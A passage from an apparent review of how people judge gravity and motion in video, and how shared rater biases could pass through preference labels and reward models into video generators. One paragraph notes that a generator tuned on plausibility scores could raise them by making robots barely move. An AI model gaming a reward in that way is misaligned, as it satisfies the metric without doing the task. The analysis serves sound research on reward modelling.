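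Raters may be able to score a throw without being able to point to what is wrong with it, which might make it hard to get more detail from them. There is a hint of this in Hecht and Bertamini. Viewers of the first animation found the overall rating easy to give, but they also had to mark the stretch of the path where the ball's motion looked strange. Many were uncomfortable with this and had to be told not to worry about it, and their marks showed no obvious pattern.

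### Predictions that miss what comes next

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021) also tested people with realistic videos of two spheres that rolled down ramps and over steps, or were set moving by a row of falling dominoes. Each video stopped after two seconds, and participants predicted which sphere would reach the ground first. They did worse than chance. Vicovaro infers that they couldn't reconstruct the relative timing of the two motions. But people who merely can't tell should be right about half the time, so many participants must have relied on the same misleading cue.

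A rater sees the landing and doesn't have to predict it. The result would apply to raters only if they judged a finished clip against the ending they had expected. That is plausible, but results with the animated pendulum and the curved tube suggest that people often give up a wrong prediction when they see the predicted motion.

One error about mirrors is unusual because it was more pronounced in real settings than on paper, as Vicovaro notes. Croucher and colleagues (2002) found that many people expect someone who walks alongside a flat mirror to see their own reflection before they are directly in front of it. Nobody in that research rated a clip of a wrong reflection, so it isn't known whether such a clip would look better than a correct one.

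### What viewers catch, accept and prefer

The table sorts these results by what they would mean for a rater's choice. A result counts as tolerance if viewers accept the wrong motion, and as a shared bias only if they prefer it to the right one. Wrong predictions and descriptions don't count as preferences. The evidence for a shared bias is strongest for curved ramps. Bozzi's finding on straight slopes is weaker because people did well with a richer display, and the one on pendulums has only partial support.

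| Event | What viewers catch | What they accept | What they prefer although it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball leaving a curved tube | A path that keeps curving, in most cases | Little, though some people still choose a curve | No majority preference |
| Object dropped from a moving carrier | Any path other than a parabola | No clear case, though about half misdescribe the true path | None found |
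| Pendulum | A curved fall after someone cuts the string at the top of the swing | Not tested | A swing that is too slow |
| Straight slope | A mismatch between slope and acceleration, in a rich 3D scene | Wheels that follow very different laws of acceleration | Speeding up, then constant speed, on a bare screen |
| Curved ramp | No clear case | No clear case | A marble whose speed follows the steepness of the ramp |
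| Throw | Large changes of speed, especially late in the flight | Odd flight paths in drawings, and edited throws in realistic animation | Possibly a flat throw that speeds up after release, but the test used the wrong gravity |
| Collision | Impossible collisions, with or without friction | Some neglect of the force from the stationary object | None found |
| Spinning object that changes shape | A sudden stop or reversal | Almost any other spin rate | None found |
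| Block tower | Probably a badly unstable tower that stays up | Possibly any heap that looks typical of a collapse | Not tested |

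## How people judge gravity and speed on a screen

The strength of gravity near the ground is a single number, about 9.81 metres per second squared. So researchers can show people falls under many different strengths of gravity, find which looks most natural, and measure how far it is from the real value.

The value people find most natural shows their bias, and the range of values they accept shows their tolerance. People who accept anything from 7 to 13 metres per second squared have a wide tolerance but hardly any bias, while people who accept only 5 to 6 have a narrow tolerance and a strong bias.

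### A chain of choices

Intara and Gureckis gave people a task much like a rater's. Participants saw pairs of animations in which one or two balls fell onto a tilted surface and bounced. Each pair differed only in gravity. Participants had to watch each animation at least twice and then choose the one that looked more natural.

Each choice also affected what the participant saw next. Suppose a pair shows gravity of 4.3 and 7 metres per second squared, and the participant picks 7. The program keeps 7 and draws a new value at random from a bell curve centred on it, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The next pair might be 7 and 12. If the participant picks 7 again, the program draws another value from the same curve. The chosen values form a chain. Statisticians use such chains, in a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to sample from distributions that they can't calculate directly. A computer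 normally decides whether to accept each new value, but here the participant does.

The method assumes that people choose value a over value b with probability

P(a chosen over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

where p(a) stands for how natural a looks. If 14 looks twice as natural as 10, people choose it two times in three, and in the long run the chain spends twice as much time near 14 as near 10. The values in the chain therefore trace out p. This is the Bradley-Terry rule from reward modelling in another form, with p(a) equal to exp(r(a)). A reward model fitted to the same choices would learn the logarithm of the curve that the chain traces.

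Each participant alternated between two chains. Intara and Gureckis discarded the first 20 choices in each chain, to let it move away from its starting value, and kept the next 30. To check the method, they first varied the direction of gravity instead of its strength. The median choice of 30 participants was within a fifth of a degree of straight down, although the values had a standard deviation of almost 14 degrees.

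People were less accurate about the strength of gravity. Intara and Gureckis recruited 50 people online for their second experiment and kept 35, after dropping those who failed very easy test questions, strongly favoured one side of the screen, or had chains that didn't cross within the first 20 rounds. The chains started at 4.3 and 14.9 m/s², on either side of the real value. The later choices had a median of 14.5 and a mean of 16.2, with a standard deviation of 8.6 and a 95% interval from 4.2 to 36.1. At face value, people prefer gravity about 50% too strong, which would make a two-metre fall take 0.53 seconds instead of the real 0.64.

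The preference is weak, though. If the values followed a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, people would choose gravity of 16.2 over real gravity only about 57 times in 100, and a reward model would score the two clips less than 0.3 points apart. These estimates are rough because they treat 35 people as one and the actual values are skewed, with a mean well above the median. Some of the upward bias may also come from the scale itself. Almost anyone would reject gravity below zero, because the balls float upward, but a chain meets no such obvious limit at 25 or 30.

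### Strong gravity or a small ball

Intara and Gureckis give another reason not to conclude that people overestimate gravity. A screen shows how fast a ball crosses the picture, but viewers have to work out the distance in metres. A marble and a basketball both fall about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, which is about three times the marble's diameter but a fifth of the basketball's. If an animator draws both at the same size, the marble has to accelerate down the screen about 15 times as fast as the basketball.

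Without other clues to size, viewers can judge only the ratio of gravity to a ball's diameter. Intara and Gureckis styled their ball to look about 25 centimetres across, so under gravity of 14.5 m/s² it accelerated by 58 of its own diameters per second squared. A ball about 17 centimetres across would accelerate by the same number of diameters under real gravity. A participant who expects gravity to be 50% stronger than it really is will therefore make the same choices as one who knows the right gravity but thinks the ball is two-thirds as wide.

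To separate these explanations, Intara and Gureckis ran a third experiment, with 29 people after exclusions. Some saw the ball in a gym and others on a desk. The ball covered the same number of pixels in both scenes, so its correct acceleration was nearly three times as high on the desk, at 1.47 pixels per frame squared against 0.51 in the gym. Participants also estimated the ball's size with a slider, and the researchers rescaled each person's choices to account for that estimate.

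People preferred faster falls on the desk, with a median of 2.36 against 1.43 in the gym, so they took scale into account to some extent. But both medians were too high, by about 60% on the desk and 180% in the gym. Misjudged size doesn't explain this if people had the same size in mind when they chose between clips as when they set the slider. The starting values might explain part of it. The program drew them from a range of 0 to 3.46, whose midpoint is more than three times the correct value for the gym, and in the experiment on direction the chains' results had still depended slightly on where they started. The 95% intervals for both scenes also include values below the correct ones, and Intara and Gureckis say the overestimate is not robust.

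Stappers and Waller (1993), in *Using the free fall of objects under gravity for visual depth estimation*, found that perceived scale affects how people judge gravity. They asked people to adjust the gravity of an animated fountain, set against a video background with perspective, until it looked natural. People reliably matched the gravity to the fountain's apparent depth, and were more accurate when the fountain sprayed many drops than when it sprayed only one.

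A rater's judgment of a fall in a generated clip probably also depends on how large the scene looks. If so, a generator could make a ball's slow fall more acceptable to raters by making the ball look bigger, without changing the fall.

### Wood and polystyrene

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by projecting a fall at life size. In *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion as shown by perceptual judgment*, Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini (2019) projected spheres 6.5 centimetres across onto a wall and showed them falling from just over two metres. Thirty students first held real spheres of wood and polystyrene, then rated the projected ones from 0 (completely unnatural) to 100 (completely natural).

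The acceleration ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 times real gravity. For wood, ratings rose sharply between 0.5 and 0.9, then stayed roughly level up to 2.1. For polystyrene, ratings decreased as gravity increased. With air resistance, a real wooden sphere would have accelerated at about 0.99 times gravity and a polystyrene one at about 0.87, so the correct falls were much more alike than the ones people preferred.

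Some of the spheres fell at constant speed, which no object dropped from this height does. People rated these falls almost as natural as the accelerating ones, with average ratings of 51 and 56. They could probably see the difference, because the accelerating spheres sped up by about 41% over the second half of their visible path, and people generally notice an increase of 25%. Vicovaro and colleagues conclude that the participants paid attention mainly to whether the speed suited the material. A rater might likewise approve a clip in which a ball falls at constant speed, if it lands at about the right moment.

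In *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*, Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021) let thirty students adjust gravity themselves, because ratings don't give a precise value for the gravity that looks most natural. Each series began at either a tenth of real gravity or two and a half times real gravity, and the student changed it in small steps until the fall looked natural. The stopping points gave a lower and an upper bound on natural-looking gravity for each material.

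The accelerations that looked natural ranged on average from 5.7 to 11.6 metres per second squared for wood and from 3.7 to 7.7 for polystyrene. Real gravity is within the range for wood but above it for polystyrene, so most people found a polystyrene sphere too fast at the correct acceleration. Vicovaro and colleagues use the midpoint of each range to estimate the most natural value, which was close to 9 for wood and just under 6 for polystyrene. Adding simulated air resistance made almost no difference.

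The bias for wood is so small that viewers might hardly see it. The bias for polystyrene is large, and at least 25 of the 30 participants set polystyrene to fall more slowly than wood. They were right about the direction, since air slows a light sphere more than a heavy one of the same size. But over this drop, air resistance makes the wooden sphere's average speed only about 8% higher, while the midpoints imply a difference of more than 20%.

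In the earlier example of a two-metre drop, clip A has the correct gravity and clip B has half that. A rater with the average ranges from this experiment would accept only clip A if the ball looked wooden, and only clip B if it looked like polystyrene. Developers couldn't correct this bias by speeding up every fall by the same factor, because the right factor would depend on what the object seems to be made of.

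### Bouncing disks and jumping people

The Japanese telecommunications company NTT said in a 2025 news release, *Discovery of Differences in the Brain's Perception of "Naturalness" in Human Jumping*, that a bouncing ball can look more natural under weaker gravity than Earth's, while a human jump looks most natural under Earth's gravity. The company's researchers tested only the jumps and took the claim about balls from earlier work.

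In *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion*, Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) showed 32 people a jumping figure made of dots. They multiplied the height and the duration of the recorded jump separately, by factors from about 0.5 to 2. Under constant gravity, the time in the air is proportional to the square root of the height, so a jump twice as high lasts 41% longer. Multiplying the height by H and the duration by T multiplies the effective gravity by H/T².

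People gave their highest ratings to jumps that came close to the square-root rule, even when the jumps were higher or lower than the original. Yokosaka and colleagues built a model that predicts each jump from its take-off speed and measures how far the actual speeds depart from the prediction. Larger departures went with lower ratings (a correlation of −0.89), and the model matched the ratings best when it assumed gravity close to Earth's. When a jump broke the rule, people objected more if it was too fast than if it was too slow. For example, a jump of twice the height in half the time, which implies eight times normal gravity, looked worse than one of half the height in twice the time, which implies an eighth of normal gravity.

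In *The psychophysics of bouncing* (Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel, 2023), thirty students watched a disk one centimetre across drop 8.5 centimetres on a monitor and bounce. They said whether it looked like a physical bounce, like a living thing moving by itself, or like neither. On average they chose the physical bounce 26% of the time at real gravity, 45% at a quarter of real gravity and 52% at a sixteenth. These averages include some impossible bounces, such as ones that gained energy, but no animation at real gravity looked like a physical bounce to more than half of the participants. The experiment didn't include gravity stronger than real gravity, so it couldn't have shown a preference for fast falls.

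NTT concludes that people have distinct mental models for different types of motion. Scale could explain the contrast just as well. Viewers know roughly how tall people are, so they can infer the scale of even a five-centimetre figure on a monitor, but a plain disk gives them no such cue. If they take the disk for a picture of a ball 16 centimetres across, the correct acceleration on the screen is exactly a sixteenth of real gravity. Yokosaka and colleagues mention another possibility, that people see too little of a very short motion to judge it. At real gravity, the disk hits the surface after only 0.13 seconds.

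NTT's *Escape from the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a magazine article about the jumping research, gives 60% of normal gravity as an example of what looks natural for a bouncing ball. The disk experiment didn't include this value. The figure matches the midpoint for falling polystyrene, but that result doesn't apply even to falling wood.

### Real footage at the wrong speed

Researchers can also change the effective gravity of real footage by playing it faster or slower. Playing a clip at k times its original speed divides every fall time by k and multiplies the effective gravity by k². At double speed, objects seem to fall under four times normal gravity.

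Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019), in *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, asked ten observers to find the fastest and slowest speeds at which 22 scenes still looked natural. Each showing lasted about a second. For most scenes, the observers accepted changes of up to about a factor of two. They accepted a significantly narrower range for nine scenes with moving people or falling objects, including juggling, tennis and a somersault.

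Viewers were much more lenient about the speed of fountains, although falling water obeys the same gravity. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that viewers may think slower water is thicker, and may attribute a change in the speed of flames or swaying trees to a change in the wind. This weakens the good-judge view's case for relying on people to judge fluids and fire, because their judgments seem to provide little information about how fast these things should move.

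Rossi, Montanaro and de’Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, asked people to restore clips to what they believed was the original speed. In the first experiment, twelve people set the clips too fast on average, by 9% for a man jumping, 3% for the same man dribbling a football and 25% for waves on a shore. The 3% was too small to distinguish from no bias. Playing the jump 9% too fast is equivalent to making gravity about 19% stronger.

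The clips looked slow to people when played at their true speed. This agrees with Intara and Gureckis, although none of the clips showed an object simply being dropped. Shrinking the picture from 21 inches to about 5 made no significant difference, so viewers may judge scale from what a scene contains rather than its size on the screen.

### Fast or slow

Some of the evidence that people expect slow falls comes from tasks in which they can't see the fall. Gravano, Zago and Lacquaniti (2017), in *Mental imagery of gravitational motion*, asked people to throw an imaginary ball upward and catch it on the way down. All of them allowed more time for the flight than it would take under Earth's gravity. When they bounced the imaginary ball off the ceiling, their timing suited a weightless ball, even when they were told to imagine normal gravity. Gravano and colleagues conclude that people don't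 use their knowledge of gravity when they imagine motion. Raters see the fall, so this result is weak evidence about their preferences.

The same caution applies to a second test in the 2019 study with wooden and polystyrene spheres. The sphere vanished partway down, and participants pressed a key when they thought it had reached the floor. On average, they pressed too late in every condition, as if the hidden part of the fall were slower than it was.

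La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, tested visible falls with good clues to size. Sixteen people sat in a life-size virtual copy of a laboratory, where a wooden ball rolled down a slope and fell off the end. They tried to hit it, then said whether its motion had looked natural. Hiding the last part of the fall in some trials didn't significantly affect the answers. The median rate of "natural" answers was 83% at real gravity, 67% at half and 27% at double.

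People in the virtual room favoured the correct gravity, and accepted a slow fall much more readily than a fast one. Missing the ball made them less likely to call its motion natural, but that doesn't seem to explain why they accepted double gravity less often than half gravity, because on average their timing was further off at half gravity. The result is hard to reconcile with the wall projections, where a wooden sphere looked as natural at 2.1 times gravity as at 0.9. The virtual room gave more clues to distance, and participants there also saw the ball roll and tried to hit it, so several differences could be responsible.

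These experiments don't establish that people generally prefer falls that are too fast or too slow. Small animations produced opposite results, which could happen if viewers were guessing the objects' size. When the display gives good clues to size, people come close to the correct gravity for wooden balls and human bodies. The best-supported bias concerns weight, since nearly all participants wanted polystyrene to fall more slowly than wood, and much more slowly than it really does. Raters might therefore push a generator toward slow falls for foam balls or empty plastic bottles, without slowing the falls of hammers or people.

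The evidence that people accept a wide range of gravity is more consistent. Even at life size, the strongest gravity that participants accepted for a wooden object was twice the weakest, so a two-metre fall could take anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.84 seconds. Participants could probably tell these falls apart, since those at the ends of the range differed from the middle one by at least 12% in average speed, about twice the difference that Vicovaro and colleagues assume people can detect. They still found all of them natural, so poor perception of speed isn't the main reason for the wide range.

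Showing raters two clips side by side may help them notice which ball falls faster, but they still need to know which speed is right. Vicovaro and colleagues describe a study by Jörges and colleagues in which gravity had to differ by 13% to more than 30% for people to tell reliably which of two flying tennis balls was under the stronger pull. When Intara and Gureckis let people compare clips directly, the participants' choices still ranged from less than half of real gravity to more than three times as much.

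## What raters of generated video respond to

Several groups have studied how people rate generated video, where a single clip can have many faults at once. They found that people often notice objects that vanish, merge or change shape, but learned much less about how people respond to motion that looks orderly but runs at the wrong speed.

### Real clips mixed with faulty ones

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 untrained viewers as well as their trained annotators. The researchers made generated counterparts of many real videos by giving each video's first frame and a caption to five generators, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.5. The third-person videos showed many kinds of physical processes, and the first-person videos showed people working in kitchens.

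Viewers saw equal numbers of real and generated clips in random order, but no viewer saw both a real clip and its generated counterpart. The clips were silent and lasted four to eight seconds. Viewers called each clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, and together they gave over 12,000 judgments.

Zhang and colleagues summarise these with Youden's J:

J = share of real clips called realistic − share of generated clips called realistic

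If viewers accept 90% of the real clips and 60% of the generated ones, J is 30%. A viewer who rejects everything catches every glitch but gets a J of zero, as does one who accepts everything. When half the clips are real, the share of correct answers is (1 + J)/2. The ranges for viewers in the table cover the five generators.

| Clips | Who judged | Youden's J | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
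| Third-person | Untrained viewers | 24.9–37.1% | 62–69% |
| Third-person | Best automated judge | 19.1% | 60% |
| First-person | Untrained viewers | 48.4–61.8% | 74–81% |
| First-person | Best automated judge | 9.8% | 55% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people detect physical errors reliably, which seems fair for the first-person clips but generous for the third-person ones.

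The share of faulty clips that viewers caught equals J plus the share of real clips they wrongly rejected, so J alone doesn't determine it. For Kling's third-person clips, J was 24.9%. Viewers therefore caught about a quarter of the faulty clips if they never rejected a real one, and about 45% if they rejected a fifth of the real ones.

Even so, the viewers' judgments were better than chance. If a rater compares a real clip with a faulty one by judging each separately, and guesses when both verdicts are the same, the chance of picking the real clip is also (1 + J)/2. A reward model fitted to such choices would score the real clip about 0.5 to 0.8 points higher in third-person scenes and 1.1 to 1.4 points higher in first-person ones, which supports the good-judge view for errors of this kind.

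However, the researchers kept only generated clips with clear glitches, which left 1,121 of the 1,500 source videos. A clip whose one error was a ball falling at half of normal gravity would have been included only if someone had noticed the slow fall during selection. The study therefore measures how often viewers notice errors that were already clear to the people who picked the clips, and it can't show whether viewers catch a fall at the wrong rate.

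### Which glitches people notice

In third-person clips, viewers were best at spotting errors in rigid objects and in solids that bend or squash, and worse with light and heat. In first-person clips, they were best with things that break, deform or mix, and worse with heat, friction, liquids and grains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes of shape and position are easy to see, while other errors are less visible or take expert knowledge to recognise.

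The weak result for liquids fits Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's finding that people are lenient about the speed of fountains. But J depends on the generators as well as the viewers, so a low value could also mean that the generators made milder errors with liquids. The same problem affects the finding that J was higher for faster processes. Zhang and colleagues think rapid change is harder for generators to model, which would give viewers more obvious errors to catch.

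The 90 trained annotators produced a much more detailed record. Two of them annotated each clip independently, and a senior annotator reviewed both sets of notes and settled any disputes. The final record shows whether the clip contains a glitch and, if so, its time (to a tenth of a second), its type, its severity and the physical behaviour it violates. For a clip of melting ice, for example, annotators noted that water sprayed out for no reason and that the ice grew as it melted.

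The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Every clip in this set was generated, so the results don't show how often the same annotators would report glitches in real footage.

The most common error in both first-person and third-person clips was what Zhang and colleagues call a breakdown of temporal coherence, in which an object's texture or fine structure changes abruptly between frames. The next most common was materials behaving wrongly in third-person clips, and objects appearing, vanishing or changing identity in first-person ones. Errors of gravity, inertia and acceleration had their own category, which was not among the most common. Generators may rarely make these errors, or annotators may rarely notice them. We can't tell which from the ratings, because nobody measured the motion.

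Glitches are so common that they also limit how often a mistaken belief about gravity can decide a choice between clips. If 83.3% of third-person clips have a glitch, and glitches occur independently in each clip, only about 3% of pairs will have no glitch in either clip. For Kling, whose third-person clips had the fewest glitches, the figure is about 7%. In the other pairs, a rater can choose the clip that looks less glitchy and ignore the fall time.

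This supports the weak-signal view for current generators, at least in the physically demanding scenes that Zhang and colleagues selected, but it doesn't remove the danger that the shared-error view describes. Liu and colleagues' dataset contains 182,000 comparisons, and three per cent of that is more than 5,000 choices, although few of them would involve a fall. As generators improve and the glitches disappear, raters will have fewer other differences to judge by, and a shared belief about how things fall could decide more of their choices.

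Trained and untrained people also seem to rank generators differently. Trained annotators found glitches in 96.4% of Kling's first-person clips and 83.5% of those from Wan 2.2, an open model. But untrained viewers had more trouble spotting the faults in these Kling clips than in the first-person clips of any other generator, perhaps because Kling's glitches were milder on average than Wan's. If so, ratings from untrained people could favour a generator that makes many small errors over one that makes fewer but worse ones.

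### Physics scores and picture quality

The weak-signal view also holds that raters who score physics are partly scoring how the video looks. Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They averaged three annotators' physics scores for each test clip and compared the results with two automatic measures, a program's estimate of how attractive the picture was and the amount of movement in the clip.

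Physics scores had a correlation of 0.09 with attractiveness and 0.002 with movement. Attractiveness therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in physics scores, so these raters were not simply rewarding pretty clips. However, a program that estimates attractiveness may overlook a melted hand in a well-lit kitchen, the sort of fault that *PHYPROBE* predicts will lower physics scores. Noise in the ratings would also weaken any correlation. The annotators scored one clip at a time, so the result may not carry over to raters who choose the better of two clips overall.

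Another study found a much stronger link between physics scores and general impressions. For *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 195 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. Eight raters from outside the research team scored how well each clip matched its prompt in objects, actions and physics, and overall. Physics scores correlated with overall scores at 0.85, compared with 0.66 for actions and 0.44 for objects.

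Pothiraj and colleagues take this to mean that physics errors affect people's overall judgment the most. But raters who disliked a clip overall could also have marked down its physics along with everything else, which psychologists call a halo effect. A correlation would appear in either case.

For 30 clips in the study, people also answered yes/no questions, such as whether a pillow visibly dented when a ball landed on it. The share of physics questions answered "yes" had a correlation of only 0.57 with the physics score, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in that score. A halo effect could contribute to the rest, but so could random error, the severity of the faults and errors that the questions didn't cover.

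Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent one such influence by having annotators score physics and fit to the prompt in separate tasks. The scores correlated at just 0.14. The two studies used different clips, scales and raters, so the contrast between them doesn't prove a halo effect, but it suggests that developers who want physics ratings should collect them separately from other judgments.

### What agreement between raters shows

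Bansal and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 75% to 80% of the time, which they consider reasonable for such a subjective task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each randomly marked a rule as "followed" 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time.

Pothiraj and colleagues measured agreement on part of their dataset with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between clips rather than disagreement between raters. It was 0.84, which is high. This counts against the strongest form of the weak-signal view, because raters responding to nothing in particular wouldn't agree so well.

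Agreement among raters doesn't show whether they judge physics well or share the same errors, because either would produce agreement. In the laboratory, most people thought the correct fall of a polystyrene sphere was too fast. Raters who made the same error would agree closely with one another in rejecting a correct clip of the fall.

### Wrong physics that looks plausible

Researchers can ask raters about specific events instead of general plausibility. For each clip, Bansal and colleagues asked a language model to write three simple physical rules that would be easy to check by eye. One example rule, for a bouncing basketball, was that the ball moves up after it hits the floor. Annotators could also list other violations they noticed.

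Annotators found that clips broke about 40% of the rules linked to conservation of mass or momentum, and fewer than 20% of those linked to reflection or buoyancy. Most of the examples are blatant, such as a frisbee that rises before the hand touches it, a golf ball that stays put after the club strikes it, and a rock that speeds up as it rolls uphill. The slow rubber ball in the invented clip B would satisfy rules of this sort, because it falls, speeds up and bounces.

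In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) use more pointed questions. They recruited 50 students and researchers with general scientific or technical backgrounds to answer eight yes/no questions about each of 100 scenes. These annotators saw selected frames, and sometimes the full clip, and were instructed to rely only on the visible evidence and the scene's caption. One question asks whether a falling apple's downward speed visibly increases between the early and middle frames.

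Asking whether a falling apple speeds up could recover information that a general rating loses. Many viewers in the laboratory accepted a fall at constant speed, but an annotator who has to answer this question is less likely to do so. An apple under half of normal gravity also speeds up, though, so the correct answer is "yes" for both the right fall and the slow one. To catch the slow fall, the question would have to ask how long it took. Meng and colleagues also favoured scenes whose physics a non-expert could recognise, so their human answers are likely to be most informative about fairly obvious errors.

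Raters can't see some physical errors unless they know something the picture doesn't show. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) scored visible physics separately from hidden properties such as weight and thickness. They gave four generators a starting frame from a real robot video, a task and a description of the scene. In 30 of the scenarios, they kept the frame and the task but changed the description, for example to say that the liquid in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses.

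Raters scored the visible physics of each clip from 1 to 4. For the changed descriptions, they also scored how well the clip showed the stated property. Of 119 such clips, 47 looked mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those didn't show the property. All four generators produced believable pours in which the supposedly thick tea didn't look thick. One pour in which the tea ran like water received the top score for plausibility.

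The raters who tolerated the watery pour of a thick liquid were following their instructions, which were to judge only the visible physics for that score. But a developer who trained a model on plausibility scores alone would reward such pours, and a robot that practised on such clips would learn to handle thick liquids wrongly.

Of the 28 clips that did show the stated hidden property, 15 still had visibly implausible physics. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser stayed put, as it should, but the robot's hand passed through it.

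Raters also gave high scores to clips with little movement. The generator MAGI had the highest average plausibility in these scenarios, 3.10 out of 4, but it completed the task in only 6.7% of its clips, often because the robot hardly moved. When less happens in a clip, raters have fewer physical errors to notice. A generator tuned only on such scores could therefore improve them by reducing movement. This may be why Liu and colleagues' guidelines for annotators call for enough movement to avoid a still scene. MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the property. Without MAGI, the share of plausible clips that ignored it falls from 72% to half.

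The raters in this study were members of the research team, mostly graduate students in computer science, so they may have known what the study was looking for. Milkey and colleagues also can't estimate how well raters would agree, because each clip has only one final set of scores.

### People and automated judges

Zhang and colleagues also tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models called nearly everything realistic, so most of their errors were failures to flag faulty clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones.

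When the researchers raised the sampling rate for Gemini 3.0 Pro from one frame per second to ten, its J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 13.7% to 8.1%, compared with 24.9% for people. Letting two of the models reason for longer changed J by about two percentage points at most.

Pothiraj and colleagues found a similar weakness with more specific questions. GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88.4% of the questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics. In one example, an earlier version, GPT-5, tended to answer "yes" and described smoke as drifting upward when the clip showed it shooting sideways, perhaps because smoke normally rises.

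The wording of the question makes a large difference. When Milkey and colleagues asked ten open models whether a clip was physically plausible, many did little better than chance. Eight of the ten improved when the researchers then asked about particular errors, such as objects that float or pass through each other, and told the models to ignore whether the robot completed its task. For scenes without a hidden property, the best model's chance of ranking a plausible clip above an implausible one rose from 55% to 75%.

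Meng and colleagues report what looks like even stronger evidence for specific questions, but much of the effect probably comes from the scoring. When they replaced all eight questions about a scene with one general question about its physics, the models' accuracy fell from between 63% and 75% to between 47% and 49%. For each scene, the correct answer is "yes" to four of the original questions and "no" to the other four. A model that gives the general question the same answer all eight times will therefore match exactly four of those answers, whatever the clip shows, so we can't learn much from the result about how well models answer general questions.

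Their comparison with people is more useful. Across the settings they tried, the highest correlation between automated and human scores for a scene was 0.293. Bansal and colleagues did somewhat better by training a model on about 50,000 human annotations. Its physics scores correlated with people's at 0.37 on new prompts, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These results favour people over the automated judges available up to about mid-2026, though newer models may do better. Most of the comparisons use human answers as the standard, so if a model correctly flagged a ball that fell too slowly and the human raters missed it, the model's score would fall. The test with real and faulty clips is less circular because the researchers knew which clips were real, but people still chose the faults. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people are better at finding errors that people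 can see, but it doesn't show whether people or models would be better at detecting a wrong fall time.

### Testing raters with an error of known size

Unlike these studies, laboratory experiments on gravity involve an error of known size, but their scenes are usually much simpler than generated video. Neither kind of study is therefore enough to predict how a rater would judge a slow fall in an otherwise convincing clip.

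Video generators could supply some deliberately wrong clips. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts for videos that break the laws of physics. But a prompt doesn't control exactly how fast a ball falls, and the generator may add unintended faults.

Altered footage would give a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues point out that reversing real video or changing its speed can make it physically implausible. Playing a real two-metre drop at 71% speed halves the effective gravity and stretches the fall to 0.9 seconds, as in clip B. The picture would stay as sharp as the original, and the ball wouldn't flicker or change shape. Researchers could mix slowed clips with untouched ones and calculate J as before, with the slowed clips in place of the generated ones.

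The three views predict different results. If people are good judges of falls, J should be clearly above zero. If they tolerate the slow fall or don't notice it, J should be close to zero. If they share a belief that things fall slowly, they should call the slowed clips realistic more often than the true ones, and J should be negative. Zhang and colleagues set negative values of J to zero, which is reasonable when every generated clip has a clear glitch. Researchers testing for shared bias would need to keep the negative values, because they would reveal it.

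## How a shared error passes from ratings into a model

If raters share a wrong belief about falling, it can change a generator only after it has affected a reward model and that model has been used to tune the generator. Both steps are simple enough to work through with numbers. The example below is invented, but its key value, 14.5 metres per second squared, is the median gravity that Intara and Gureckis's participants chose for a bouncing ball.

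Suppose raters score a fall by its effective gravity g:

r(g) = −4(ln g − ln 14.5)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A clip with gravity of 14.5 m/s² gets the best possible score, zero. A clip with half or twice that gravity scores −1.9, and one with the correct gravity, 9.81 m/s², scores −0.61.

### What more labels can and can't fix

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, raters pick the 14.5 clip over the correct one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.61)), or about 65%. If a developer collects 100 such choices, the wrong clip will usually get between 55% and 74% of them. With 10,000 choices, the range narrows to between 64% and 66%. The extra labels only make the reward model more likely to score the wrong clip higher.

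Majority voting amplifies a shared error. If three raters judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the wrong clip wins 72% of the time, and its lead in the fitted reward grows from 0.61 to 0.92 points.

A shared error can pass into a model even if raters don't influence one another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show how this works for a different problem. They hypothesize, but haven't measured, that stressful working conditions shift what raters of language models prefer. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people whose chance of picking one answer has shifted by δ, the overall share of labels for that answer is off by f × δ, no matter how many labels there are. Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it reduces the effective number of independent opinions in a dataset. In their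 illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

Random error, unlike shared error, does not shift the reward's peak. If 9.81 replaces 14.5 in the formula, raters are as noisy as before, and 35 in 100 still pick the 14.5 clip over the correct one. But the reward now peaks at 9.81, and more labels locate that peak more exactly.

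Wide tolerance can be represented by keeping the peak at 9.81 and replacing the 4 with 0.1. The correct clip then beats the 14.5 clip only 50.4% of the time, a lead of about 0.015 points. A slightly sharper picture worth 0.2 points would outweigh that lead by a factor of 13.

How real rating errors divide among these types has to be measured, and may vary by task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets for language models was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgments were about values, on which people may not have settled opinions, so the figure doesn't carry over to ratings of physics. But the finding does make it risky to assume that rating errors cancel out.

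### Tuning a generator on the biased reward

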